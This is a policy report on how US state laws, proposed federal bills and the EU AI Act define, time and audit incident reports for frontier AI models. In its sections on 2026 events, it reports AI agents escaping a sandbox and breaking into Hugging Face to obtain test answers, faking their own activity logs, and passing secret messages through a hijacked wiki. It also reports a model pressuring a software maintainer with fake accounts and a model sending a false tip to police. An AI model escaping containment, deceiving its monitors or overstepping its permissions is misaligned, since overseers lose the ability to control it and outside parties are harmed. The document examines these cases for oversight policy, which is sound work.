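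Charnock and colleagues propose a shorter list of questions about capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They would ask how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also include models already sold to the public if the company uses them for sensitive work such as generating training data, whereas the format from Delaney and colleagues focuses on systems riskier than the public versions. The broader scope would reveal more about how far a company relies on AI to build AI. Companies might resist this because competitors could learn from the answers. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries and giving regulators the details.

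### Privacy, private hardware and open weights

People put medical, legal and business secrets into their conversations with AI models. Investigators want detailed logs to reconstruct incidents, but protecting privacy means keeping as little data as possible for as short a time as possible. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes work out who wrote supposedly anonymous text, so removing names does not resolve the conflict. Reporting totals threatens privacy less, because a regulator can learn how many requests a company blocked without reading them. The company still has to examine conversations to produce the count.

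Where a model runs determines who has the logs. If a customer installs the model on its own servers, the developer may see none of the traffic and have to rely on what the customer reports. A sales contract could require the customer to report incidents, but the customer can only report those it notices.

Open weights make the problem worse because the developer may not know who its users are. Stein and colleagues point out that a cloud company that runs an open model for someone still receives usage data. But under the state laws, a host that only runs the model has no duty to report. If thousands of people run the model on their own computers, no central log exists.

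A developer can still search public forums, software repositories and malware for traces of its model. It can also build identifiable patterns into the model's outputs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this among the tracing methods that need more research. Such a pattern may link a harmful text to a model, but it does not show how many other people made similar requests. If the evidence shows that an open-weight model is dangerous, the developer can stop distributing it but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

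## Deciding whether an event must be reported

Monitoring can turn up thousands of odd events, and a developer must decide which ones the law requires it to report. The US state laws list four kinds of event, and the EU's AI Act lists kinds of harm. Both lists fit poorly with the 2026 incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) interfered with computer systems outside the companies that ran them.

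### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

Under SB 53, which is in force, the California State Legislature counts any of these as a critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
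4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the first item, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only when someone is hurt as a result. The injury might come months later and be hard to trace to the stolen copy. A single injury is enough, however, and the act sets no minimum severity.

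The second item is much harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read it as requiring harm on the full scale of a catastrophic risk. If a model acting without human oversight ran a cyberattack that cost hospitals $400 million but injured nobody, this item would not apply, because the damage would be less than $1 billion. The act also excludes harm from information that was available elsewhere in much the same form, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

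SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The phrase could cover a model copying itself to an outside server, or an agent continuing for a minute after someone tells it to stop. This ambiguity matters little because few such events would hurt anyone and so meet the injury condition.

Deception is the only item that requires no harm, but it must meet several conditions. The model must deceive its own developer, so lying to a customer does not count, and the deception must be aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. If researchers plant a monitoring program to see whether a model will secretly disable it, the result is not reportable, because the test was designed to elicit that behaviour. If the model disables the same program during ordinary coding work, this exclusion does not apply, but the developer must still judge whether the event demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

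The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since a company that had to report every bad test result would have a reason to test less. But it means the state may not hear about the clearest evidence of deception a company has.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a wider definition, in California *Labor Code section 1107*, that covers models below the computation threshold and counts property damage from stolen weights. It helps determine which employees the law protects but does not expand what the company must report.

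### How the other laws differ

New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, lists the same four items, according to the New York State Assembly's text. It does not count a fall in share value as property damage, so stock-market losses after an incident do not count toward the $1 billion. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the governor signed it also lists the same four items, and Arnold and Llerena find that all three states define the term identically.

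The July version of the proposed FRONTIER Act would remove the injury condition from two of the items. According to the bill text on Rep. Trahan's website, any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would be reportable, and so would any loss of control. The bill does not define loss of control either, so whether an event must be reported would depend on the meaning of that phrase in many more cases. The bill keeps California's conditions on deception.

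Under the EU's AI Act, which is in force, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of the listed harms (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025), with no minimum number of victims. Suppose one person dies after following a model's dangerous medical advice. California would probably not require a report, because nobody stole or lost control of the model and the death toll is far below 50. In the EU, the provider of a model with systemic risk would have to report the death if the advice led to it, even indirectly.

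act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the events for which the voluntary Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines. These include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights. For deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to make the event reportable.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | July FRONTIER Act (proposed) | EU AI Act and Code |
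|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Yes | Yes under the Code, if the breach is serious |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes | Only through its consequences |
| Deception of the developer | Yes, with the conditions above | Yes, with the same conditions | Only through its consequences |
| Death of one person | Only if theft of weights or loss of control caused it | Same causes | Yes |
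| Serious harm to property | Only above $1 billion, in a catastrophe of a listed kind | Same | Yes |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Only through the items above | Same | Yes |
| Breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | No | No | Yes |

The EU definition also has gaps. It refers to AI systems, but the duty falls on providers of models, which other companies build into systems. The Commission has drafted guidance on what counts as a serious incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* notes that the draft covers only high-risk systems, not the separate duty for general-purpose models.

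### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test.

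Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth item of California's definition could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met each of that item's conditions but doubted that they had met them all. Public accounts at the time did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

Later evidence makes the deception condition easier to meet. Mission Local (2026) reports that METR found in late August that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs directly subverts a developer's monitoring.

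Commentators disagree about whether the exclusion for evaluations covers OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats it as covering the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena doubt this, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment and, as far as they know, did not plan for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the statute better, because the act excludes tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer, and a test of hacking ability is not designed to elicit that.

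The case therefore depends on whether the breach demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because an intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. However, the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and these agents did both. The act does not set a baseline for measuring the increase, so a company that already believed its models could do this might conclude that the breach demonstrated nothing new.

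California has taken the narrow view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke before METR published its finding about the faked logs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) also say that the breach triggered no mandatory report under SB 53, but they cite Mission Local's article, so theirs is not a separate legal opinion. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien (2026) judge that the breach probably falls below the thresholds in all three states.

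Under the July FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control. Covino and colleagues date the escape to around 9 July and the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July. It is hard to argue that a company controls agents when it does not know they have escaped. However, Arnold and Llerena warn that "loss of control" is difficult to prove and arguably does not fit this breach.

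In the EU, whether the event must be reported depends on its consequences, which investigators were still establishing when HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) examined the case. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches looks like the closest fit, and OpenAI has signed the Code. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* raises another obstacle, which is that the Act's duties apply once a provider has placed a model on the market. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. That argument would not automatically cover GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model that took part.

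HSF Kramer also points out that the victim of such an attack may have to report it under data protection and cybersecurity law, whether or not the attacker was human. That report would go to a different authority, and the victim may not know that an AI developer was involved. Hugging Face disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI said the agents were its own.

### Other events of 2026

TNW reports that OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, made about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, but OpenAI still filed an incident report with the European Commission. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy, so the filing does not show whether the law required it.

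The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, and that no harm resulted. The model plainly deceived the maintainer, but the fourth item applies only if it also deceived Anthropic to get around Anthropic's controls or monitoring.

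Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped, and Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case, which Fortune reported the same month, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, where it was marked as spam. This case also does not meet the deception condition if the police were the only ones deceived.

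Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models. If this one took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the states' reporting duty would not apply to it, whatever it did. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents with such models.

| Event | State laws | July FRONTIER Act (proposed) | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | California says no; disputed. Decided by "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Probably yes, as loss of control | Disputed. Decided by the consequences and by whether the Act covers an unreleased model |
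| German wiki | No, on the known facts. No injury, and no known deception of the developer that meets the other conditions | Arguable, as loss of control | OpenAI filed a report; unclear whether it had to |
| Claude Mythos 5 in the UK test | No, on the known facts. Decided by whom the model deceived | Disputed, since the testers had deliberately given it internet access | Probably no, unless the attempted attack counts as a serious cybersecurity breach |
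| Claude on government websites | No, on the known facts. No injury, and no known deception of Anthropic | Depends on whether working around a restriction is loss of control | Probably no. Decided by the lack of serious harm |

The New York and Illinois laws would produce the same results once they apply, unless the states' agencies interpret the shared wording differently. All the classifications except those for the Hugging Face breach and the EU filing are inferences from public accounts, and evidence from company logs could change them.

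### Arguments for and against a wider trigger

Arnold and Llerena object that under the current triggers, a developer must establish that an event involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe before it has to report, even though authorities want reports partly to find out whether such things have happened. At the other extreme, a government would learn of an event that killed 50 people even if no one had to report it. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) notes that California's emergency office must send the governor and legislature an anonymised annual summary of critical safety incidents. Because the triggers are so narrow, that summary could be empty even in a year when several companies' agents broke into outside systems.

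Minor events can also warn of serious ones. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents took over the wiki that spring. Under a rule that covered unauthorised use of outside systems, a regulator could have learned then that agents were getting out, if OpenAI recognised what it was seeing. Such a report might not have prevented the later breach, but it would have given someone outside the company a reason to ask about containment before July.

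The first argument against a wider trigger is that it could produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. Suppose five developers each run 100,000 agent tasks a day, and the agent exceeds its permissions in one task out of 10,000. That would be 50 events a day, or about 18,000 a year. If an official spent two hours on each, the work would occupy more than 20 people full-time. The EU unit that enforces the rules for general-purpose models has 36 people, according to TNW.

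If the duty is broad and vague, company lawyers who fear a penalty for not reporting will file whenever they are in doubt and disclose as little as possible. A serious warning can then go unread among hundreds of uninformative reports. The California emergency office made a related point when it told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company.

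These objections are strong against a duty to file a separate report on every near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not), but much weaker against a duty to report when an agent breaks into another company's servers. The public record of 2026 contains only a handful of such break-ins. Arnold and Llerena would require only a short notice for a wide range of events and detailed disclosure for a few. They would also let a regulator adjust the list of reportable events by rule, so that types of event could be dropped once they were well understood.

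### Choosing what triggers a report

A harm threshold is the easiest trigger to apply, because a death or a large loss is usually documented. But it produces reports only after the damage has occurred, and it misses dangerous failures that hurt nobody. A low threshold can still be useful. The EU's would cover single deaths that the American states' thresholds exclude.

Under a trigger based on control failures, whether an event must be reported depends on what the model did. Covino and colleagues propose that Congress ask AI companies how often a model used inside the company has escaped a sandbox, entered a system without permission, obtained credentials nobody issued to it, disabled monitoring or changed its own permissions. These events could serve as the definition of a control failure. A company can check its logs for each of them without deciding whether the model "deceived" anyone.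 The definition would need a minimum level of seriousness, since an agent that opens one wrong folder has also entered a system without permission.

A capability trigger would cover discoveries as well as failures. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected evidence of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, even if the model stayed within its limits. Such a discovery might matter more than a minor escape. Whether it is unexpected depends on what the company predicted, so a regulator would also need to see the predictions.

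Periodic totals suit near misses better than individual reports do. According to act legal, the EU Code already requires a full report on a serious incident to include any patterns from monitoring that can reasonably be connected to it, such as data on near misses. The authority therefore learns about these near misses only after the incident, when knowing about them earlier might have helped prevent it. A quarterly count by type, with a few examples, would arrive sooner and take less time to read than separate filings.

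Nearly everything the public knows about the events of 2026 comes from voluntary reporting. Such reporting tends to penalise candour, because companies that disclose incidents attract scrutiny that silent ones avoid. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence did not mean they had no failures. By September, Mission Local also included Meta among the companies that had disclosed them.

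### What aviation's near-miss system offers

American aviation has dealt with the same problem for half a century. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

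The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began receiving the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send reports to the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

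The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement, except when they involve accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has no recorded violation in the previous five years. This gives people a selfish reason to report.

The system has received more than two million reports and now receives about 100,000 a year. At least two analysts read each report, looking first for urgent hazards, and choose a portion for fuller study. NASA has issued thousands of safety alerts as a result. A recipient can therefore manage a large volume of reports if it can sort them quickly and does not have to investigate them all. The number of reports does not measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report and some do so mainly for legal protection.

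Aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. US aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident. The same applies to certain listed failures, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control malfunction, even if nobody is hurt. The closest equivalent for AI would be a short list of control failures that must be reported, with a confidential channel for everything less serious.

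The confidential part would be harder to copy. A report from one of several hundred thousand pilots is easy to make anonymous, but only a few companies train frontier models, and the details of a sandbox escape could identify the company. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies pool and anonymise their reports. This would protect the companies better but remove some of the technical detail that makes a warning useful.

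Individual engineers could report instead, as pilots do. SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. An engineer who saw an agent escape a sandbox without causing harm could not be sure that either description applied.

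## Filing an incident report on time

A developer has between 24 hours and 15 days to report an incident, depending on the law and the kind of harm. The period always starts when the developer learns certain facts, not when the incident happens, and the laws differ on which facts those are.

### What starts the clock

California's act, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days to report after "discovering the critical safety incident", in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. The reporting section does not define discovery. A company could start counting when an engineer sees an alert, when the security team confirms what happened, or when its lawyers conclude that the event meets the legal definition. These moments can be weeks apart, and under the last reading a company could postpone its deadline by taking longer over the legal analysis.

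From 2027, Illinois will require a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has occurred. The quoted wording comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same test in the signed act. The deadline depends on the facts the company had, regardless of what it concluded from them, so a company with strong evidence of an incident can't wait for its lawyers to agree that one occurred. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which is only a proposal, has the same wording.

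Under New York's law, also effective in 2027, the 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). The earlier of the two probably applies, although the statute does not include the words "whichever comes first". A company will nearly always have grounds for a reasonable belief before it makes a formal determination, so if it could count from the determination, the reasonable-belief trigger would have no effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor's signing memo mentioned only the determination, so a company that relied on the memo could file late.

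The state provisions on reporting also do not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. Under US medical device rules, a manufacturer becomes aware of most reportable events as soon as any of its employees does. An AI developer would be wise to assume the same.

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) counts the time allowed for filing a report from when a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. When the harm happens in another company's product, the signatory may not learn of that involvement until long after the event.

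Every reporting deadline depends on when the developer learns of the incident, so poor monitoring delays the duty to report. OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Even if the FRONTIER Act had been in force, a report would have been due no earlier than 21 July 2026, ten days after the attack began.

### The deadlines

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers the bill covers.

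| Instrument | Status | Ordinary deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days from discovery | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 24 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 24 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Proposed | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 24 hours |
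| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Sooner, as the Commerce Department decides |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness, by type of harm | No separate rule |

A developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must warn an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours. In Illinois, this warning is separate from the ordinary report, as Morrison Foerster explains.

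In the three states, this rule covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and the theft of a model's weights does not qualify until it has led to a death or injury. The rule would not require a company to warn anyone if it learned that thieves planned to use its stolen model against a hospital the next day, though most companies would presumably call the police anyway. The July FRONTIER Act would close this gap by counting the theft itself as an incident.

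The Code's four deadlines, as act legal lists them, are:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights

A company has twice as long to report a death as a breach, probably because a breach or a power failure can spread while the authorities wait for a report, whereas it often takes time to establish whether a model contributed to someone's death.

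After the first report, a signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

### What a report must contain

The state laws require very little information in an incident report. The reporting forms in all three states cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model.

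A company could probably meet these requirements with a three-sentence report saying that an outsider copied the weights of one of its frontier models on 1 March, that an attacker later used the copy to disable hospital equipment, which injured a patient, and that internal use played no part. The state would not learn from this report how the outsider got in, whether the outsider still had access, or what the company was doing about it.

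The European Commission published a much longer template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template follows the Code's list of contents.

| Information | State forms | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Yes | Start and end dates |
| Why the event qualifies | Yes | No separate item |
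| Link to internal use | Yes | No separate item |
| What happened | Short, plain statement | Chain of events, direct and indirect |
| Harm and who suffered it | No separate item | First report |
| Model involved, and evidence of its role | No separate item | First report |
| Company's response, and advice to the authorities | No | First report |
| Root-cause analysis | No | By the final report |
| Related patterns, including near misses | No | By the final report |

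A provider has to report only what it knows at the time. If the first report is missing information, the provider must record that. The report's level of detail should match the severity of the incident. The Commission also states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal questions whether this will hold in practice.

The root-cause analysis covers the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around. This suits theft of a model less well than a case where a chatbot gave a user lethal advice, because a thief can copy the model's files without the model producing any output. The company would have to explain the security failure elsewhere in the report, most naturally in the chain of events.

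The New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets New York's office adopt rules that require further information after an incident, and the July FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce add items by regulation. Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), has a longer list in its text. It would require a developer to describe, as far as it knows them, any suspected attacker, the method of attack, the weakness in the system and the safeguard that failed.

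A developer may know little about an incident if another company has modified its model. New York's signing memo therefore allows the report to describe the limits of the developer's knowledge.

### Who receives the reports

In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review them. The office or the Attorney General may then pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before passing on a report, they must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

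New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office may share them with any other government body, taking into account how severe the incident was and whether the danger continues, and it must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the Attorney General both receive each report from the start and must review it.

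In Europe, providers send incident reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. Providers also state on the template what they recommend these recipients do. This could be useful if, for example, a provider wants help getting a stolen model removed from servers in several countries.

The state provisions do not require the recipient of a report to investigate, reply by a certain date or warn other developers. They provide for sharing reports only with government bodies. If a thief exploited a software flaw at one of five AI companies that use the same software, the state might never warn the other four. NASA's aviation reporting system exists largely to issue such warnings, and they are the feature of it that the AI laws most obviously lack.

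The July FRONTIER Act would send reports to the Under Secretary of Commerce and let state attorneys general opt in to receive them. Moran's bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours of a report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of any supplemental report.

Moran's bill also gives developers a reason to be frank, because no government could use the information in a report to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. The company would still be liable for the incident if investigators could prove it from other evidence, and agencies could use the report to deal with a danger to the public. But the protection is broad enough that a regulator that learned from a report that a company's security was inadequate might have to find other evidence of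 this before ordering improvements.

All three states must also produce annual summaries of the incidents they have reviewed, without naming companies. California's are due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. The first Californian summary should give some idea of how the duty worked in its first year, but the statute requires "anonymized and aggregated information", not specifically a count of reports.

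### A worked example: stolen weights

Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 a company discovers that an outsider has copied the weights of its frontier model. The company does business in all three states, sells the model in the EU and has signed the Code. Nobody has been injured.

At 09:00 on Monday 8 March, the company learns that criminals used the copy to attack a hospital, seriously injuring a patient. The table gives the deadlines at each stage as if the two federal bills were already in force and covered the company.

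| Instrument | Theft, no injury | Injury discovered on 8 March |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report | Tuesday 23 March |
| New York | No report | 09:00 on Thursday 11 March |
| Illinois | No report | 09:00 on Thursday 11 March |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (proposed) | 09:00 on Thursday 4 March | Amend the first report as necessary |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Monday 8 March | Supplement the first report |
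| EU Code (voluntary) | Saturday 6 March | Tuesday 23 March, or Thursday 18 March if the patient has died |

In all three states, if the attack is continuing and threatens more lives, the company must also alert the police or another suitable authority by 09:00 on Tuesday 9 March. The FRONTIER Act would set the same deadline.

The Code sets the deadline for submitting a framework in business days but the deadlines for incident reports in days, so a company should not assume that weekends give it extra time. If it files on 6 March, its first update is due by 3 April. If the incident is resolved on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June. It is hard to say when a theft of weights is resolved, because the company may never know whether it has found every copy. On a strict reading, it would have to send updates every four weeks for as long as a copy might be in circulation.

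The company may also be unsure whether the stolen model caused the injury. Suppose that on 8 March it knows only that the attack code resembles its model's work, and investigators confirm the link at 09:00 on Wednesday 10 March. If the company counted from the confirmation, it would report to Illinois by Saturday 13 March and to California by 25 March. Illinois could reply that the resemblance and the known theft already supported a reasonable belief on 8 March, so a report on 13 March would be two days late. Counting from 10 March is easier to defend in California, whose law uses the word "discovering".

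The AI Office would hear of the theft by 6 March, but California authorities might not hear of it until 23 March, even if the company is headquartered in San Francisco.

### How reports go wrong

The 72 hours include nights and weekends, and a company that escalates slowly can easily miss the deadline. In the example, an engineer might learn of the injury on Monday morning and spend a day checking it before telling a manager on Tuesday. If the manager called the lawyers on Wednesday and they asked for one more day, the company would miss the Thursday morning deadline in New York and Illinois, even if everyone acted in good faith. A company can reduce this risk by telling staff to contact a named person, on call at all hours, as soon as they suspect one of the listed events.

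Waiting for certainty causes similar delays, but companies have little reason to wait. All three states let a developer amend its report later, and the first report under the Code is expected to have gaps.

A company that files in several places within a few days can also contradict itself. It might tell the AI Office on Saturday that the thief copied one model, then tell Illinois the following Thursday that the thief copied two. Both statements may have been honest, but if the company doesn't correct the first, that statement will look like concealment. A single record of what the company knew and when would help keep its filings consistent.

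To reduce duplicate filings, each state can designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own, and a developer can then meet the state's requirement by following those rules. New York would still require a copy of each report when it goes to the federal authorities. Illinois would accept only a federal regime that also requires independent audits. Congress has not yet passed a law of this kind, so companies will probably have to file separately for now.

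Follow-up is the weakest part of the state laws. A developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it but does not have to, so the three-sentence report above could be the last information a state receives about the theft. The Code and Moran's bill both require further reports.

### Late and missing reports in other industries

Medical device makers have had reporting duties for decades, and many still miss their deadlines. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined more than four million manufacturer reports filed between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers generally had 30 days to report an event after learning of it. About 71% of the reports arrived on time, about 9% arrived after more than 180 days, and many of the rest lacked a usable date. A small number of manufacturers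 filed most of the late reports.

These figures cover only reports that were filed. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that less than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals were reported to the regulator. Hospitals had no federal duty to report them until Congress imposed one in 1990. Businesses that build products on a frontier model are in much the same position as hospitals were before then, because they may see a failure first but the state laws place the duty to report on the model's developer.

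Cybersecurity offers a rare case in which investigators could count the victims independently. The FBI secretly spent about seven months inside the network of Hive, a gang that locked organisations' files and demanded payment. It found that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported the attacks to law enforcement. Many of them had no legal duty to report, so the figure is a poor guide to compliance with a mandatory rule, but it shows that there can be far fewer reports than incidents.

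Frontier developers might do better than either group, because they are few, wealthy and under close public scrutiny. But they have to interpret terms such as "loss of control", so they have more room to decide that no report is due than a device maker has when a patient dies.

### Speed and accuracy

Early accounts of an incident are often wrong, which is one argument for California's 15-day deadline. A false alarm could lead an authority to warn hospitals about a danger that does not exist. Staff who are trying to stop an attack also have little time for paperwork. The deadline would be reasonable if the only purpose of reports were to compile annual statistics.

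But an authority may also need to act on a report. It can help trace a stolen model or warn likely targets only if it hears while the danger continues, so a correct account that arrives after two weeks may be useless for this. Federal drafters seem to have moved toward faster reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the June draft of the federal legislation allowed 15 days and the July bill cut this to 72 hours.

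Separating the first notice from the full explanation removes most of the conflict between speed and completeness. A company can fill in the four items on a state form within hours, mark what is uncertain, and investigate the causes afterwards. The Code works this way, although it gives a company five days to report stolen weights, which is longer than a first notice should take. New York and Illinois set a shorter first deadline but don't require a second report. Of the arrangements now in law or under discussion, a 72-hour notice followed by the Code's updates and final report would serve authorities best. New York may be able to come close to this without new legislation by using its power to require more information after an incident.

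## Defining what an audit examines

A developer writes its own incident reports, and each report covers a single event. An auditor can examine months of the developer's work, including decisions that never led to an incident. What the auditor can find depends on the question the law requires the audit to answer, the standard for judging the answer, the period the audit covers and what triggers it.

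| Check | Status | Question | Standard | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 1 January 2028 | Did the developer substantially comply? | The act's framework and transparency duties, and the company's own framework | Every year |
| July FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Proposed | Did the developer follow its framework? | The company's own framework | Every year |
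| July FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Proposed | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| EU AI Act inspection | In force | Does the provider comply, and what systemic risks does the model pose? | The Act's duties | When the regulator decides |
| SAFE AI Act evaluators | Discussion draft | Is the model safe enough to use or release? | Government safety standards | Before internal use and before deployment |

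### The Illinois audit clause

Under the act as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with "the requirements of this Section". That section requires the developer to publish a framework and follow it, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of risk from internal use, and not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

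The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to compare the company's logs with the incident reports it sent to the state. The audit still covers part of how the company handles incidents, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them. If the framework requires staff to review every serious alert and they ignored half of them, the auditor should find that out.

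The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied". It must also describe any material deviations, explain them and recommend ways to comply better. The act does not define "substantially" or "material". Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run twelve tests before release, then runs eleven on time and the twelfth two weeks after customers get the model. One auditor might call this a material deviation, because the developer released the model without a result it had promised to consider. Another might find substantial compliance, because the developer ran every test and the late one found no problems.

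The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, meaning the procedures and lines of authority that make staff follow the framework. This includes checking whether the company has put senior people in charge and given them enough power. If a safety officer has formal authority to delay a release but the chief executive has overruled every attempt, a competent auditor would report it.

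The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, such standards cover how to plan the work, gather evidence and stay independent. They do not specify how safe an AI model should be, so the auditor has only the statute and the company's framework to judge safety against.

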